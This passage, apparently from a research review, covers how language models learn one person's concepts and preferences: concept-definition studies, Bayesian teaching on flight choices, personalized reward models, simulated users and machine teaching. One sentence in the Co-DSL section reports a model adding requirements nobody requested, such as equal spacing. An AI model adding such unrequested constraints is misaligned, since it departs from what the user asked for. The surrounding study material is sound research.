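The system then searches for images that the definition doesn't clearly include or exclude, and shows several that are unclear for the same reason, such as salads with creamy dressing. The participant labels them and explains any label that differs from the model's, perhaps saying that a light drizzle would be fine but this is too much. A model drafts several revised definitions, and the system tests each against all the labels so far and keeps the one with the highest F1 for the next round. The participant can also edit that definition by hand.

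The main difference from *Agile Modeling* is the choice of images. *Agile Modeling* showed people the images that the network classified with low confidence, but these may not be the ones people are unsure about. The network can classify a creamy salad as healthy with high confidence when the person has never considered whether it is.

Khani and Ribeiro's *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (2023) proposed another way to find useful cases. Their method trains a small model that approximates the person's concept from a few examples, then has GPT-3 write new cases and asks the person to label those on which the small model and the general model disagree. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong. The search also helps catch lessons that a model applies too broadly. For example, someone who teaches a model that "I'm Muslim" expresses no sentiment may find that it now treats "I love Islam"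 as neutral too.

#### What 45 minutes of deliberation achieved

Nine people took part in the *Agile Deliberation* study. Each did two 90-minute sessions, one on "healthy food" and one on "paid to play", meaning clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. In one session they used the new system, and in the other they searched for borderline images and wrote the prompt themselves. After about 45 minutes of work on the definition, participants labelled 200 test images. The table gives the average F1.

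| Concept and method | Starting description alone | Automatic breakdown | After the participant's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, new system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, new system | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

F1 averaged 10.5 points higher with the new system than with the starting description, and about 7 points higher than with an automatic breakdown of the concept based on the method from *Modeling Collaborator*. Almost all of the gain came from precision, while recall fell.

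The averages for "healthy food" give a rough count of disagreement cases. For every 100 images that participants using the new system called healthy, the starting description accepted about 300, of which 99 were right and 201 wrong. The final definition accepted about 190, of which 84 were right and 107 wrong. The participants' work therefore corrected roughly half of the disagreement cases, but it also made the model wrongly reject about 15 images it had correctly accepted before. The model learned a substantial amount, but participants would still reject most of the images it accepted.

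The last row of the table is very different because the people who worked by hand on "healthy food" happened to mean much the same by it as the model did. F1 started at 0.82, and their work lowered it slightly. If both groups started from the same description and labelled the same images, this group must have called more than twice as many of them healthy as the other group did. People who already mean what the model means by a concept have little to teach it, and trying to spell out that meaning can make the model worse.

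This difference also makes the comparison between the two methods unreliable. With nine participants split between two concepts, each row covers only four or five people, and those with stricter ideas of healthy food happened to fall in one group. On healthy food, scores rose 10 points with the new system and fell 3 by hand, but that gap may be due more to the participants than to the system. On "paid to play", where the starting scores were closer, scores rose 11 points with the new system and 8 by hand.

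Another problem is that participants labelled the test images only after spending 45 minutes with a definition that a model had helped to write, so they may have adopted some of its distinctions. The comment studies avoided this by collecting the test labels first, but this meant they missed real changes of mind.

When Wang and colleagues gave the definitions to two smaller Qwen models, F1 was 5 to 10 points higher than with the starting description, so the improvement didn't depend on wording that suited only Gemini.

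### Corrections that are hard to put into words

Studies published in 2026 help explain why people get stuck. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners correct a model's scores for material such as essays, job applications and patient records. Participants asked for changes in a chat, and after each request the system rewrote the scoring prompt and scored everything again. One participant said, "I don't know how to phrase this." Another wanted to change a few scores, but the model rescored everything. A third expected a change to affect many candidates, but it affected very few.

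Chopra and colleagues concluded that ordinary language was often too imprecise for controlling a model. Their system, Attune, lets people drag a record to the score it should have or edit a written rule, and it treats these corrections as constraints when it rescores the records. Eight specialists in fields such as healthcare and law tried it and quickly trusted the criteria it derived from the data, though their trust doesn't show that the scores matched their judgement.

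People designing spatial concepts in *Co-DSL* (2026), such as how objects should line up in a room, had similar trouble. When they disagreed with the system but couldn't say what to change, they labelled examples and let it try to fix the concept. The model also added things nobody had asked for, such as a requirement for equal spacing when one participant was working on alignment. Participants agreed or strongly agreed that every finished concept matched the intended behaviour, but the *Promptimizer* experiment is a reason for caution about such ratings.

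A correction in words can also fail because it doesn't identify what the person and the model disagree about. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a poster meant to appeal to a five-year-old that comes out "too childish". The trouble might be the colours, the lettering or the pictures, so a request to make it less childish could fix one of these and spoil another.

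### Why the personal boundary takes longer

A short description teaches a model most of what a person's concept has in common with other people's, which is why the first few minutes help so much. The model has to learn the rest from cases where the person disagrees with others, and one label teaches it little. If the cook rejects a creamy salad, the model learns something about cream but nothing about smoothies. Someone who can state the general rule avoids this problem, but the words in the rule have default meanings too. The cook and the model may disagree about how much cream is "too much," just as they may disagree about what is "healthy." A participant in the comment study described the same problem with the model: "For words they labeled as extreme, I might not think as extreme."

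In the image studies, nearly all the measured progress is also of one kind, with people teaching the model to leave things out. For the *Agile Deliberation* participants with a strict idea of healthy food, the starting description had a recall of 0.99, meaning it missed almost nothing that they considered healthy. Almost every disagreement was therefore an image that the model accepted and they didn't.

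The way researchers gather test images probably contributes to this. They start from a huge collection and sample images across the range of their classifiers' scores. High-scoring images mostly fit the usual meaning, and low-scoring ones mostly show something unrelated, such as a car. Images like the cook's pork belly, which she considers healthy but the model doesn't classify that way, would seldom turn up. These studies therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about narrowing a default meaning but very little about extending it to cases it excludes.

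These studies also provide little evidence about the newest models. The most recent study to score a classifier against each person's own held-out labels used Gemini 2.5. A current model would probably follow a long definition more faithfully and overlook fewer of the examples in its prompt, which should help people who can say what they mean. It is less likely to help when the person hasn't conveyed where the boundary lies, just as greater capability helped little when Wu and Xiao withheld the new meanings of familiar words.

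## Can a model infer what one person prefers from that person's choices?

People also show what they want without labelling anything. The cook might never tell a model which meals she considers healthy, but if it suggests three dinners each evening and sees which one she makes, it has evidence about what she likes.

A choice is harder to interpret than a label. If a shopper picks the lentil soup over the frozen lasagne and the nuggets, she may care about the ingredients, the price or the cooking time. She may not like the soup much, only more than the other two. A choice between two soups that differ only in price would be easier to interpret, but everyday options usually differ in several ways. The model has to infer her preference, meaning how much weight she gives each feature, and then apply it to dinners she hasn't seen.

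### Five rounds of choosing flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task simple enough that the ideal inference can be calculated exactly. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which flight the user wanted. It can't ask the user any questions.

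The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where a negative weight means preferring low values. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. Four features with five possible weights each give 625 combinations, or 624 users after excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

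Suppose a user gives price a weight of −1, duration −0.5 and the rest 0. A flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8 scores −0.6, while one with a price of 0.5 and a duration of 0.1 scores −0.55. The user picks the second flight, even though price matters more to them and the first is cheaper. An assistant that saw only this choice might wrongly conclude that the user doesn't care about price.

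The models are compared with a program called the Bayesian assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, as Bayes' rule requires if users never make mistakes. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores best on that average.

After each round, the researchers tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

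| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Five of the eight models gained three points or fewer from the last four rounds, but Llama 3 70B gained 13. The comparison with people is rough because people served only 48 of the 624 users and were scored only on the flights in the five rounds, not on the 100 new sets.

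Gemma 2 9B did no better when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, gave it the features as numbers or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. Part of the problem was applying preferences. Even when the prompt included the Bayesian assistant's estimate of what the user wanted, only 38% of the model's recommendations were right. When the researchers instead asked it to rate the user's preferences and calculated the best flight from those ratings themselves, the result was right 48% of the time. The model had evidently inferred something about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations.

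### Assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight

Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), wrote in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. That rule corresponds to "low in fat and sugar" in the cook example.

This describes some models better than others. Before seeing any of a user's choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted that the user would favour cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. Gemma 2 9B mostly predicted no preference, except for fewer stops. Gemma's recommendations were still worse for users who differed more from its predictions, by about ten percentage points for each unit on a distance scale that ran to about 2. The study's clearest example of the cheapest-flight rule comes from its human participants. One simulated user wanted to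 leave early and didn't care about price, but in two of the three choices the researchers describe, participants most often guessed the cheapest flight.

The rule works fairly well for real travellers. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights for themselves. Most wanted cheap flights, and the original models predicted their choices well from the start but didn't improve with further rounds. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched ones participants had stated, Gemma 2 9B scored about 60%, up from 37%.

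The low scores in the table therefore come partly from the mix of users. Among the 624 users, as many want expensive flights as want cheap ones. This mix is good for testing whether a model adapts, because no fixed guess can succeed, but it exaggerates how badly a default would serve the public. A default would still serve people with unusual preferences badly, and they are the ones who need the model to learn from their choices.

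### Why good guesses taught more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in these conversations always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended whatever the Bayesian assistant would have guessed, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Accuracy after five rounds was as follows:

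| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on a Bayesian assistant's guesses, some of which are wrong, can teach a model more than training on correct answers, likely because the model can't see why the correct answers are right. After one choice, even the Bayesian assistant picks the user's flight only 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, training on the correct answer rewards the model for a recommendation that nothing in the conversation supports. A Bayesian guess always follows from the choices so far, so the model can learn from every conversation how to get from the evidence to a recommendation.

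This may not be the whole explanation. Over enough conversations, the unsupported answers should average out and the model should learn the same thing, but the researchers saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples.

They did rule out two alternative explanations. The first was that any wrong answers would help, by keeping the model from memorizing its training data. When they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The second was that the Bayesian assistant was passing on a correct assumption about how common each kind of user is. With teachers that started from Gemma's own expectations or from the opposite, Gemma still reached 71% and 66%, above the 61% it got from correct answers.

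Bayesian teaching on flights alone also improved Gemma's accuracy on other products. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt. Training on correct answers about flights raised accuracy less, to 53% on hotels and 61% on shopping. A preference for washable shirts has nothing to do with flights, so the model must have learned something more general about using a person's choices. Training directly on the shopping task raised accuracy on that task further, to 84%.

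The fine-tuned models and the Bayesian assistant did worse with real people than with simulated users. The participants' choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time, either because they chose carelessly or because ratings of four features don't capture what they wanted. The models with Bayesian teaching still improved over the rounds and did better than the Bayesian assistant. The assistant's method is exact only for users who always follow their preferences, because a single mistaken choice makes it permanently rule out the person's true preferences. A version that allowed for occasional mistakes, like the 5% of wrong labels assumed for the cook, would avoid this.

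#### Wrong beliefs or unused ones

A bad recommendation can come from a wrong belief about the user or from a failure to act on a correct one. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in the fine-tuned versions of Gemma. They trained linear probes to read the model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations, then applied the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to those beliefs to choose a flight. They scored all choices by how often they matched the Bayesian assistant's.

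The model trained on Bayesian guesses matched it 84% of the time by itself and 86% when the rule acted on the model's beliefs. The model was therefore using its beliefs nearly as well as the rule could, and most of the remaining error came from the beliefs. The model trained on correct answers matched it 69% of the time by itself and 78% with the rule, so its beliefs were worse and it also made less use of them.

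The researchers also changed a model's beliefs about the user directly, by replacing some of its activations with ones typical of a user who strongly wanted, for example, a short flight. They then checked whether its recommendations changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changed its recommendations would score 50% on this test. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%.

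The conclusion about where the errors occur depends on how well the probes work. If a probe misses part of what the model has inferred, the 86% is too low, and the model may be losing more than two points by not using what it inferred. The study also covers only one task, and its models were already small and old when it appeared in October 2026.

### What newer models can do

The flight experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) provides some slightly newer evidence from an abstract task in which models judged which kind of rule had produced a sequence. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted their answers in the right direction as they saw more evidence, but their probabilities were often far from the correct ones.

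*JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which is much more recent and closer to the question, tests whether 54 models can infer unstated preferences from records of the daily lives of 15 real users. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 73.2%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 72.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 70.0%. The smallest models scored about 51%. Of the 254 test items, 111 were positive, so a model that always answered no would be right 56% of the time.

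The best models clearly infer something about a person's preferences, and accuracy mostly rises with model size and from one generation to the next. They are still far from perfect, but some errors may be unavoidable because people don't always act on their preferences. The test doesn't include an exact Bayesian assistant for comparison, so it can't show how much better a model could do. It also has only 15 users, too few to show much about how scores vary between people with common and unusual tastes.

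### Predicting which answer a person will like

Chatbot answers differ in far more ways than flights do, so nobody can list every possible preference and rule out the wrong ones. Developers instead use a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

An ordinary reward model is trained on everyone's pooled choices. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that this treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats, a chatbot trained on the pooled choices will be direct with everyone. A personalized reward model also takes a few of one user's past choices as input and predicts which answer that user will prefer.

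In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a model that writes out its reasoning. It reads three of the user's earlier requests, each with the answer the user chose and one the user rejected. It then writes a description of the user, turns this into weighted criteria for the current request, and scores each candidate answer against them. It predicts that the user will prefer the answer with the higher total.

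The criteria depend on the request. When one user asked for music recommendations, the model gave creativity and depth 10 points out of 100 and had no criterion for philosophical engagement. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the model left out creativity and gave philosophical engagement 15 points.

The model learned this in three stages. It first imitated good examples that another model had written. It was then rewarded for predicting the right answer and for writing criteria that covered what users had said they wanted. Finally, it trained on a growing share of difficult pairs.

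#### How much the user's own choices add

The researchers tested P-GenRM on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that it takes at least three choices to show a consistent pattern. That may be right, but it is strange that the third choice adds eight points and the fourth adds nothing. Each figure also has a standard error of about two points.

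For comparison, a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the whole population's choices, with no information about the individual user, scored 67.2%. P-GenRM did worse than this when it had only one or two of a user's choices, so information about what people generally like was more useful than a personal profile based on so few choices. Three earlier kinds of personalized reward model scored 57% to 58%, also well below the population model.

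With three choices, P-GenRM performed best. The table also includes results for PRISM, a dataset in which 720 people rated chatbot answers, many on controversial topics.

| Dataset and model size | Population only | P-GenRM, three choices | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 8 billion parameters | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 70 billion parameters | 71.1% | 73.4% | 2.3 |
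| PRISM, 8 billion parameters | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.1 |
| PRISM, 70 billion parameters | 63.4% | 66.2% | 2.8 |

These gains are modest, especially for a benchmark whose users and requests were chosen because personalization should matter for them. Some of the gain may come from P-GenRM's written reasoning, which the population model lacks, rather than from knowing the user.

In another experiment, which separates these better, the researchers had the smaller P-GenRM score answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, much as the moderator could test her model with another moderator's examples. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. Accuracy was therefore about six to eight points higher with the user's own choices than with those of similar people. The best results, 75.9% and 68.1%, came from averaging the scores from 16 sets of criteria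 written for the user together with those from eight similar users.

### Errors that lean towards what is popular

Population-only models do well because most choices are common ones. A personalized model can also rely on what is common, even when it has better information about the user. In *PrefMoE*, Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026) call this "group preference collapse". In their example, models predict that users will like yoga, the group's most popular activity, when those users prefer something else.

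The study tested models that accept images as well as text, using 50 users with known preferences in entertainment, travel, lifestyle, shopping and fashion. The prompt described the user's preferences, so the models only had to use them, not infer them.

The researchers measured collapse with yes-or-no questions about things the user did not like. An answer counted as collapse if the model said the user liked the thing and that thing was more popular than what the user actually preferred. Across nine open models, the collapse rate was 50% to 72% without training on these users and 31% to 65% after ordinary fine-tuning.

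With the researchers' method, PrefMoE, the rate fell to between 11% and 27%. PrefMoE stores what users have in common separately from how each user differs, and gives rare preferences more weight in training. For each question, it selects the relevant stored preferences.

One weakness of this measure is that a model that answers yes too readily will also score high, because most of the disliked things were more popular than the user's own preference. One fine-tuned model reached 79% when the questions followed a ten-turn conversation, which is possible only if at least 79% of the disliked things were more popular in this sense. So even a model whose answers didn't depend on popularity would make most of its false acceptances in the popular direction.

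Results for common and rare preferences are more convincing. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 50% for users with common preferences and 28% for users with rare ones. PrefMoE raised these to 73% and 53%, a large improvement for users with rare preferences, though the gap between the groups only narrowed from 22 points to 20. Lyu and colleagues also used models much weaker than current ones. Current models follow a stated definition almost perfectly and would probably make better use of a stated preference too.

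### What simulated users leave out

Studies of personalization often use simulated users, because real people are expensive and soon tire of comparing answers. A common method is to give a model a persona, such as a retired teacher or a young engineer, and ask which answer that person would prefer. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, found that this produces simulated users whose preferences are too similar. They had 1,000 personas choose among eight good answers to each request. On close to 90% of the requests, a majority of the personas chose the same answer. A model could therefore predict most of their choices by picking the most popular answer, without learning anything about the individual.

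For their own benchmark, Zollo and colleagues defined each simulated user as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models that score answers differently. One user might follow one model's scores almost entirely, and another might combine three. This made the users' preferences much more varied, and a majority agreed on the best answer for only about half of the requests.

Such users may still be easier to learn than real ones. They differ from one another only in ten weights, and if one weight dominates, a learner only has to work out which reward model the user resembles. They also never get tired, contradict themselves or change their minds. This can matter a lot. In the flight study, even the Bayesian assistant did substantially worse with people than the 81% it reached with simulated users. A real person may also care about something that none of the ten reward models measures, as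 the cook cares about knowing what is in her food.

Zollo and colleagues expect methods that succeed with varied simulated users to help with real ones too, though they don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose tasks include telling apart 120 breeds of dog. Hardly anyone needs a computer to do that, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better on practical tasks.

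Simulation also allows exact scoring. Qiu and colleagues knew each simulated user's true preferences, so they could test a model on 100 new choices after every round and measure how close it came to the best possible guess. They could also control how often users made mistakes, and show that random errors didn't explain the success of Bayesian teaching. Nobody can do this with real people, whose preferences we know only through what they say and choose.

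Simulated users are therefore well suited to finding out why a method works, but only tests on real people can show whether it works for them. Such tests should report results separately for the choices where a person departs from what most people would pick, which correspond to the cook's disagreement cases. P-GenRM's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it predicts these choices. A model could gain five points by predicting popular choices more reliably and still miss most of what is particular to the user.

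## What teaches a concept best: examples, definitions or questions?

A model can learn from a person's everyday choices without any effort from her, but it may then learn mostly what people in general like. Suppose a cook is willing to spend five minutes teaching it what she means by "healthy". She could label some meals, write a definition or let the model ask her questions. In theory, a few well-chosen examples can be very effective. In experiments with language models, adding examples to a definition has helped little. But the cook's examples would be useful because she disagrees with the model, and most examples in those experiments involved no such disagreement.

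### How few examples a teacher needs

Suppose the cook considers a meal healthy if less than 30% of it, by weight, comes from packets. The learner knows that the cook uses a percentage cut-off but not what it is. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of finding such a cut-off to within a thousandth of the range of possible values.

If the cook labels random meals, she needs about 1,000 of them. The cut-off could be anywhere between the closest healthy and unhealthy meals, and with *n* random meals that gap is about 1/*n* of the line. If the learner chooses the meals for her to label, about ten are enough, because each label halves the gap and 2^10 is 1,024. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two meals, one just below 30% and one just above it, however precise the result has to be.

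Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the target. A target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that singles it out from the alternatives available to the learner. Early work assumed learners that keep every rule consistent with the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extended the idea to learners that settle on one rule, as most modern ones do. These learners can also need few examples. The support vector machine, a common method, puts its boundary midway between opposite examples, so two points can teach it a flat boundary in any number of dimensions.

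All this depends on the teacher knowing how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the point with a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. If the teacher wants to convey a slope of 2 and the learner uses ordinary least squares, the single point *x* = 1, *y* = 2 is enough. Ridge regression, a method that pulls its estimates towards zero, instead computes the slope as

*xy* / (*x*² + λ)

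where λ is the strength of the pull. If λ is 1, the same point teaches a slope of 1. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher has to show the point *x* = 1, *y* = 4, which isn't on the line at all.

The pull towards zero acts like a prior. If the cook knew how strongly a model favoured the usual meaning of "healthy", she could exaggerate in the same way, but she doesn't know this, and she would have to give the model some false labels. The cut-off example also assumes that the learner is attending to packets. Two real meals on either side of the cut-off would differ in many other ways, so the model might instead conclude that the cook objects to salt.

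A learner can also misjudge whether an example fits a rule. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) studied this in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave it a number and asked which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divided it. They had already measured how often the model made mistakes when checking each divisor separately. When the number was one with few such mistakes, the model gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and often every time. A teacher who ignored these mistakes could pick numbers for which the model answered wrongly more than half the time, and for some numbers every time.

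Stronger models hardly ever make these arithmetic mistakes, but any model could misclassify a stew as coming from a packet and then learn the wrong lesson from the cook's label. This is a problem for the two-example strategy because the meals closest to a boundary are usually the easiest to misjudge.

### Learners that report what they have understood

A teacher can find out what a learner has understood by testing it on new cases, or the learner can volunteer the information. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) studied learners that volunteer it. Their simulated robot learned how much weight to give each feature of an arrangement from pairs of arrangements in which one was better.

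When the robot chose the pairs itself, it needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach a set level of agreement with the true weights. With a teacher who always knew exactly what it had learned, it needed about 0.8. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, it needed about 1.1, because they spent rounds on things it had already learned.

To reduce this waste, the robot began each teacher's turn by showing a pair it could already rank, chosen to correct what the teacher was likely to believe about the robot. This brought the figure down to about 0.95. A statement that only summarized the robot's average belief was less useful, and didn't help at all with 20 or more features.

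Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot ended up closer to the true preferences with targeted statements than with summaries or no statements, but the effects were small. Targeted statements were not clearly better than summaries when counting only the improvement from participants' own lessons. The analysis left out sessions where the robot chose its own questions, so it doesn't show that a robot learns better from ordinary people's lessons than from its own questions.

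The cook can get a similar report by asking the model what rule it has inferred. If it answers "low in fat", she knows what to correct. She should also have it label a few meals, since the flight experiments showed that a model may not use what it has inferred.

### How much one model can convey to another

A definition can name the relevant feature directly if words can capture the concept. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a concept one language model can convey to another. They used 1,270 concepts for judging texts in eight areas, including humour, peer review and patents. One was whether a joke ends with a surprise.

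Their measure tests how much of a concept a model can recover from labelled examples. One model labels texts using a prompt that describes the concept. A second model sees 30 of the labelled texts, but not the prompt, and writes a rule to explain the labels. The first model then labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the second model's rule. The more closely the two sets of labels match, the more of the concept the second model has recovered.

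The score is the mutual information between the two sets, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Suppose there are 100 new jokes, and the original prompt and the reconstructed rule each accept 50. If they agree on a share *a* of the jokes, the mutual information is

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂ (1 − *a*)

| Agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 bits |
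| 62.5% | 0.046 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

Mutual information is a better measure than simple agreement when a concept is rare. If the original prompt accepts only five of the 100 jokes, a rule that rejects everything agrees with it 95% of the time, but its mutual information is 0 because it has recovered nothing about the concept. But the measure can't detect wrong labels. If the first model marks long jokes instead of surprising ones, and the second works out the rule "long jokes", the score is perfect. Where human labels were available, though, prompts with higher scores tended to match them better.

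#### Which concepts got through

Spangher and colleagues ran this test on 14 open models with 1 to 73 billion parameters, using the best wording they could find for each concept. They set a bar based on how well models recovered simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They also looked at how recovery changed with model capability.

| Result | Concepts | Typical examples |
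|---|---|---|
| Reached the bar | 321 | The mechanics of a setup and punchline |
| Still rising | 884 | Whether a story's imagined world is coherent |
| Levelled off below the bar | 65 | A comic voice, a community's in-jokes |

The 65 concepts that levelled off were more likely than the others to depend on identity, social groups or facts outside the text. They aren't simply vague, since people agreed moderately or well on 28 (76%) of the 37 for which Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement. For example, trained annotators largely agree on whom a dark joke targets. Among the concepts that models could convey or were getting better at conveying, 679 had such studies, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. How well people agree on a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether models can convey it.

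The number 65 is not very reliable, because other ways of measuring capability gave 12 or 273. A test with the much stronger GPT-5.6 doesn't settle the matter, because all 65 concepts were below the bar, but so were 64 of 65 comparison concepts from the other groups.

Part of the difficulty came from the texts. Models had judged many of the humour concepts on short Reddit jokes, and they recovered these concepts better with published humour pieces. The Reddit jokes, like the cook's soup and nuggets, may not have been able to separate the intended concept from the usual one.

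### Why extra examples barely helped

Spangher and colleagues had expected examples to convey some of what definitions couldn't. They added labelled texts to the definitions in several ways and measured how recovery changed. The table shows some of the results. Small differences between rows mean little because the rows use different models and concepts.

| Examples added to the definition | Concepts | Change in bits |
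|---|---|---|
| Up to five, chosen to bring labels closer to those of two large models | 236 | +0.002 |
| Six that the reconstructed rule was most likely to get wrong | about 150 | +0.001 |
| Three pairs of similar texts with opposite labels | about 120 | +0.004 |
| Four random texts, two accepted and two rejected | 449 | +0.006 |

In the first of these tests, recovery rose from 0.046 to 0.048 bits. With evenly split labels, that would be like raising agreement from 62.5% to 62.8%. The small gain is only limited evidence against selecting examples, because the selection procedure was so strict that 131 of the 236 concepts received no examples. But the other tests didn't have this problem, and across all the tests, no way of choosing or writing examples clearly beat arbitrary ones.

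Even the small benefit of random examples came largely from getting the model to accept any texts at all. With only a definition, Llama-3.3-70B rejected every text for 121 of the 449 concepts, which left nothing to recover. Four labelled texts led it to accept some texts for 39 of these. Examples that the models wrote themselves helped no more than random ones. When asked for two absurdist jokes and two that weren't absurdist, three models each wrote four jokes and then labelled all four absurdist.

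Examples also worked less well than a rule. When the second model passed on four labelled texts without writing a rule, recovery fell from 0.036 to 0.022 bits with Qwen2.5-14B. Passing on all 30 texts raised it only to 0.028. With four texts, most of the recovery remained even when the researchers scrambled the labels, so the model was getting more from the texts than from their labels.

#### What this means for one person's concept

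In nearly all these tests, a model labelled the examples, usually the same model that would use them, and usually by following the definition. Such examples can't correct the model's understanding of the concept. It would be much the same if the cook asked a model for some healthy meals and pasted its answers back into the prompt. Her pork belly example is more informative because the model would have labelled it differently. Similarly, the models in Wu and Xiao's study gained almost nothing from their own explanations of a term.

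The tests therefore show that examples of what a model already thinks add little to a definition, but they leave open whether a person's examples would add more. The pairs of similar texts differed from the two meals on either side of the cook's cut-off in two ways. The model itself had decided which text in each pair to accept, and the researchers chose the pairs by overlap in spelling, so the two texts needn't have been near any boundary in meaning. Spangher and colleagues also note that they never tested examples chosen to separate a concept from its closest rival, as the pork belly does.

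One test used labels that didn't come from a model. Models judged whether humour pieces were by a particular author, for 12 authors who wrote for the website McSweeney's. The models had either a description of the author's voice or six pieces by the author and six by others. An author's voice is a personal concept in a sense, though the author hadn't tried to teach it to anyone.

The four models in the planned comparison were on average only 2.2 percentage points more accurate with the examples than with the description, less than the five points the researchers had set as their standard. Llama-3.1-8B lowered that average because it did 7.5 points worse with examples. The other three models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, did about five to seven points better. The description was also a strong baseline, since another model had written it after reading the author's work. The comparison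 covered only 12 authors, so it is weak evidence that larger models can learn something from real examples that a good description leaves out.

### Letting the model ask

People often don't think to mention what a model needs to know. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues gave 388 people five minutes each to convey one of three things: which articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. GPT-4 interviewed some of them, while others wrote a description. In the article task, others labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

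Open-ended questions led to better predictions than every alternative in the article and email address tasks, and did about as well as written descriptions in the stolen bread task. For articles, the alternatives included labels on a random selection and on a deliberately varied one. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. But only the article task included labelled examples, so the evidence that questions work better than examples comes from one fairly small comparison, with 20 to 30 people per method, using a model from 2023.

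An answer to a question can apply to more cases than a label on one example. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone describes an interest in science but forgets to mention tennis, which comes up only in reply to the model's question about hobbies. That answer applies to every article about tennis. A label on a single tennis article would not have shown whether the person liked the sport, the player or the website.

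Questions could also change what people think, especially if they are forming their concept as they go. Li and colleagues found that people who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the test cases much like people who had only written a description. This suggests that the questions didn't sway people much, but the comparison used group averages, which would hide shifts in opposite directions.

#### Choosing the next question

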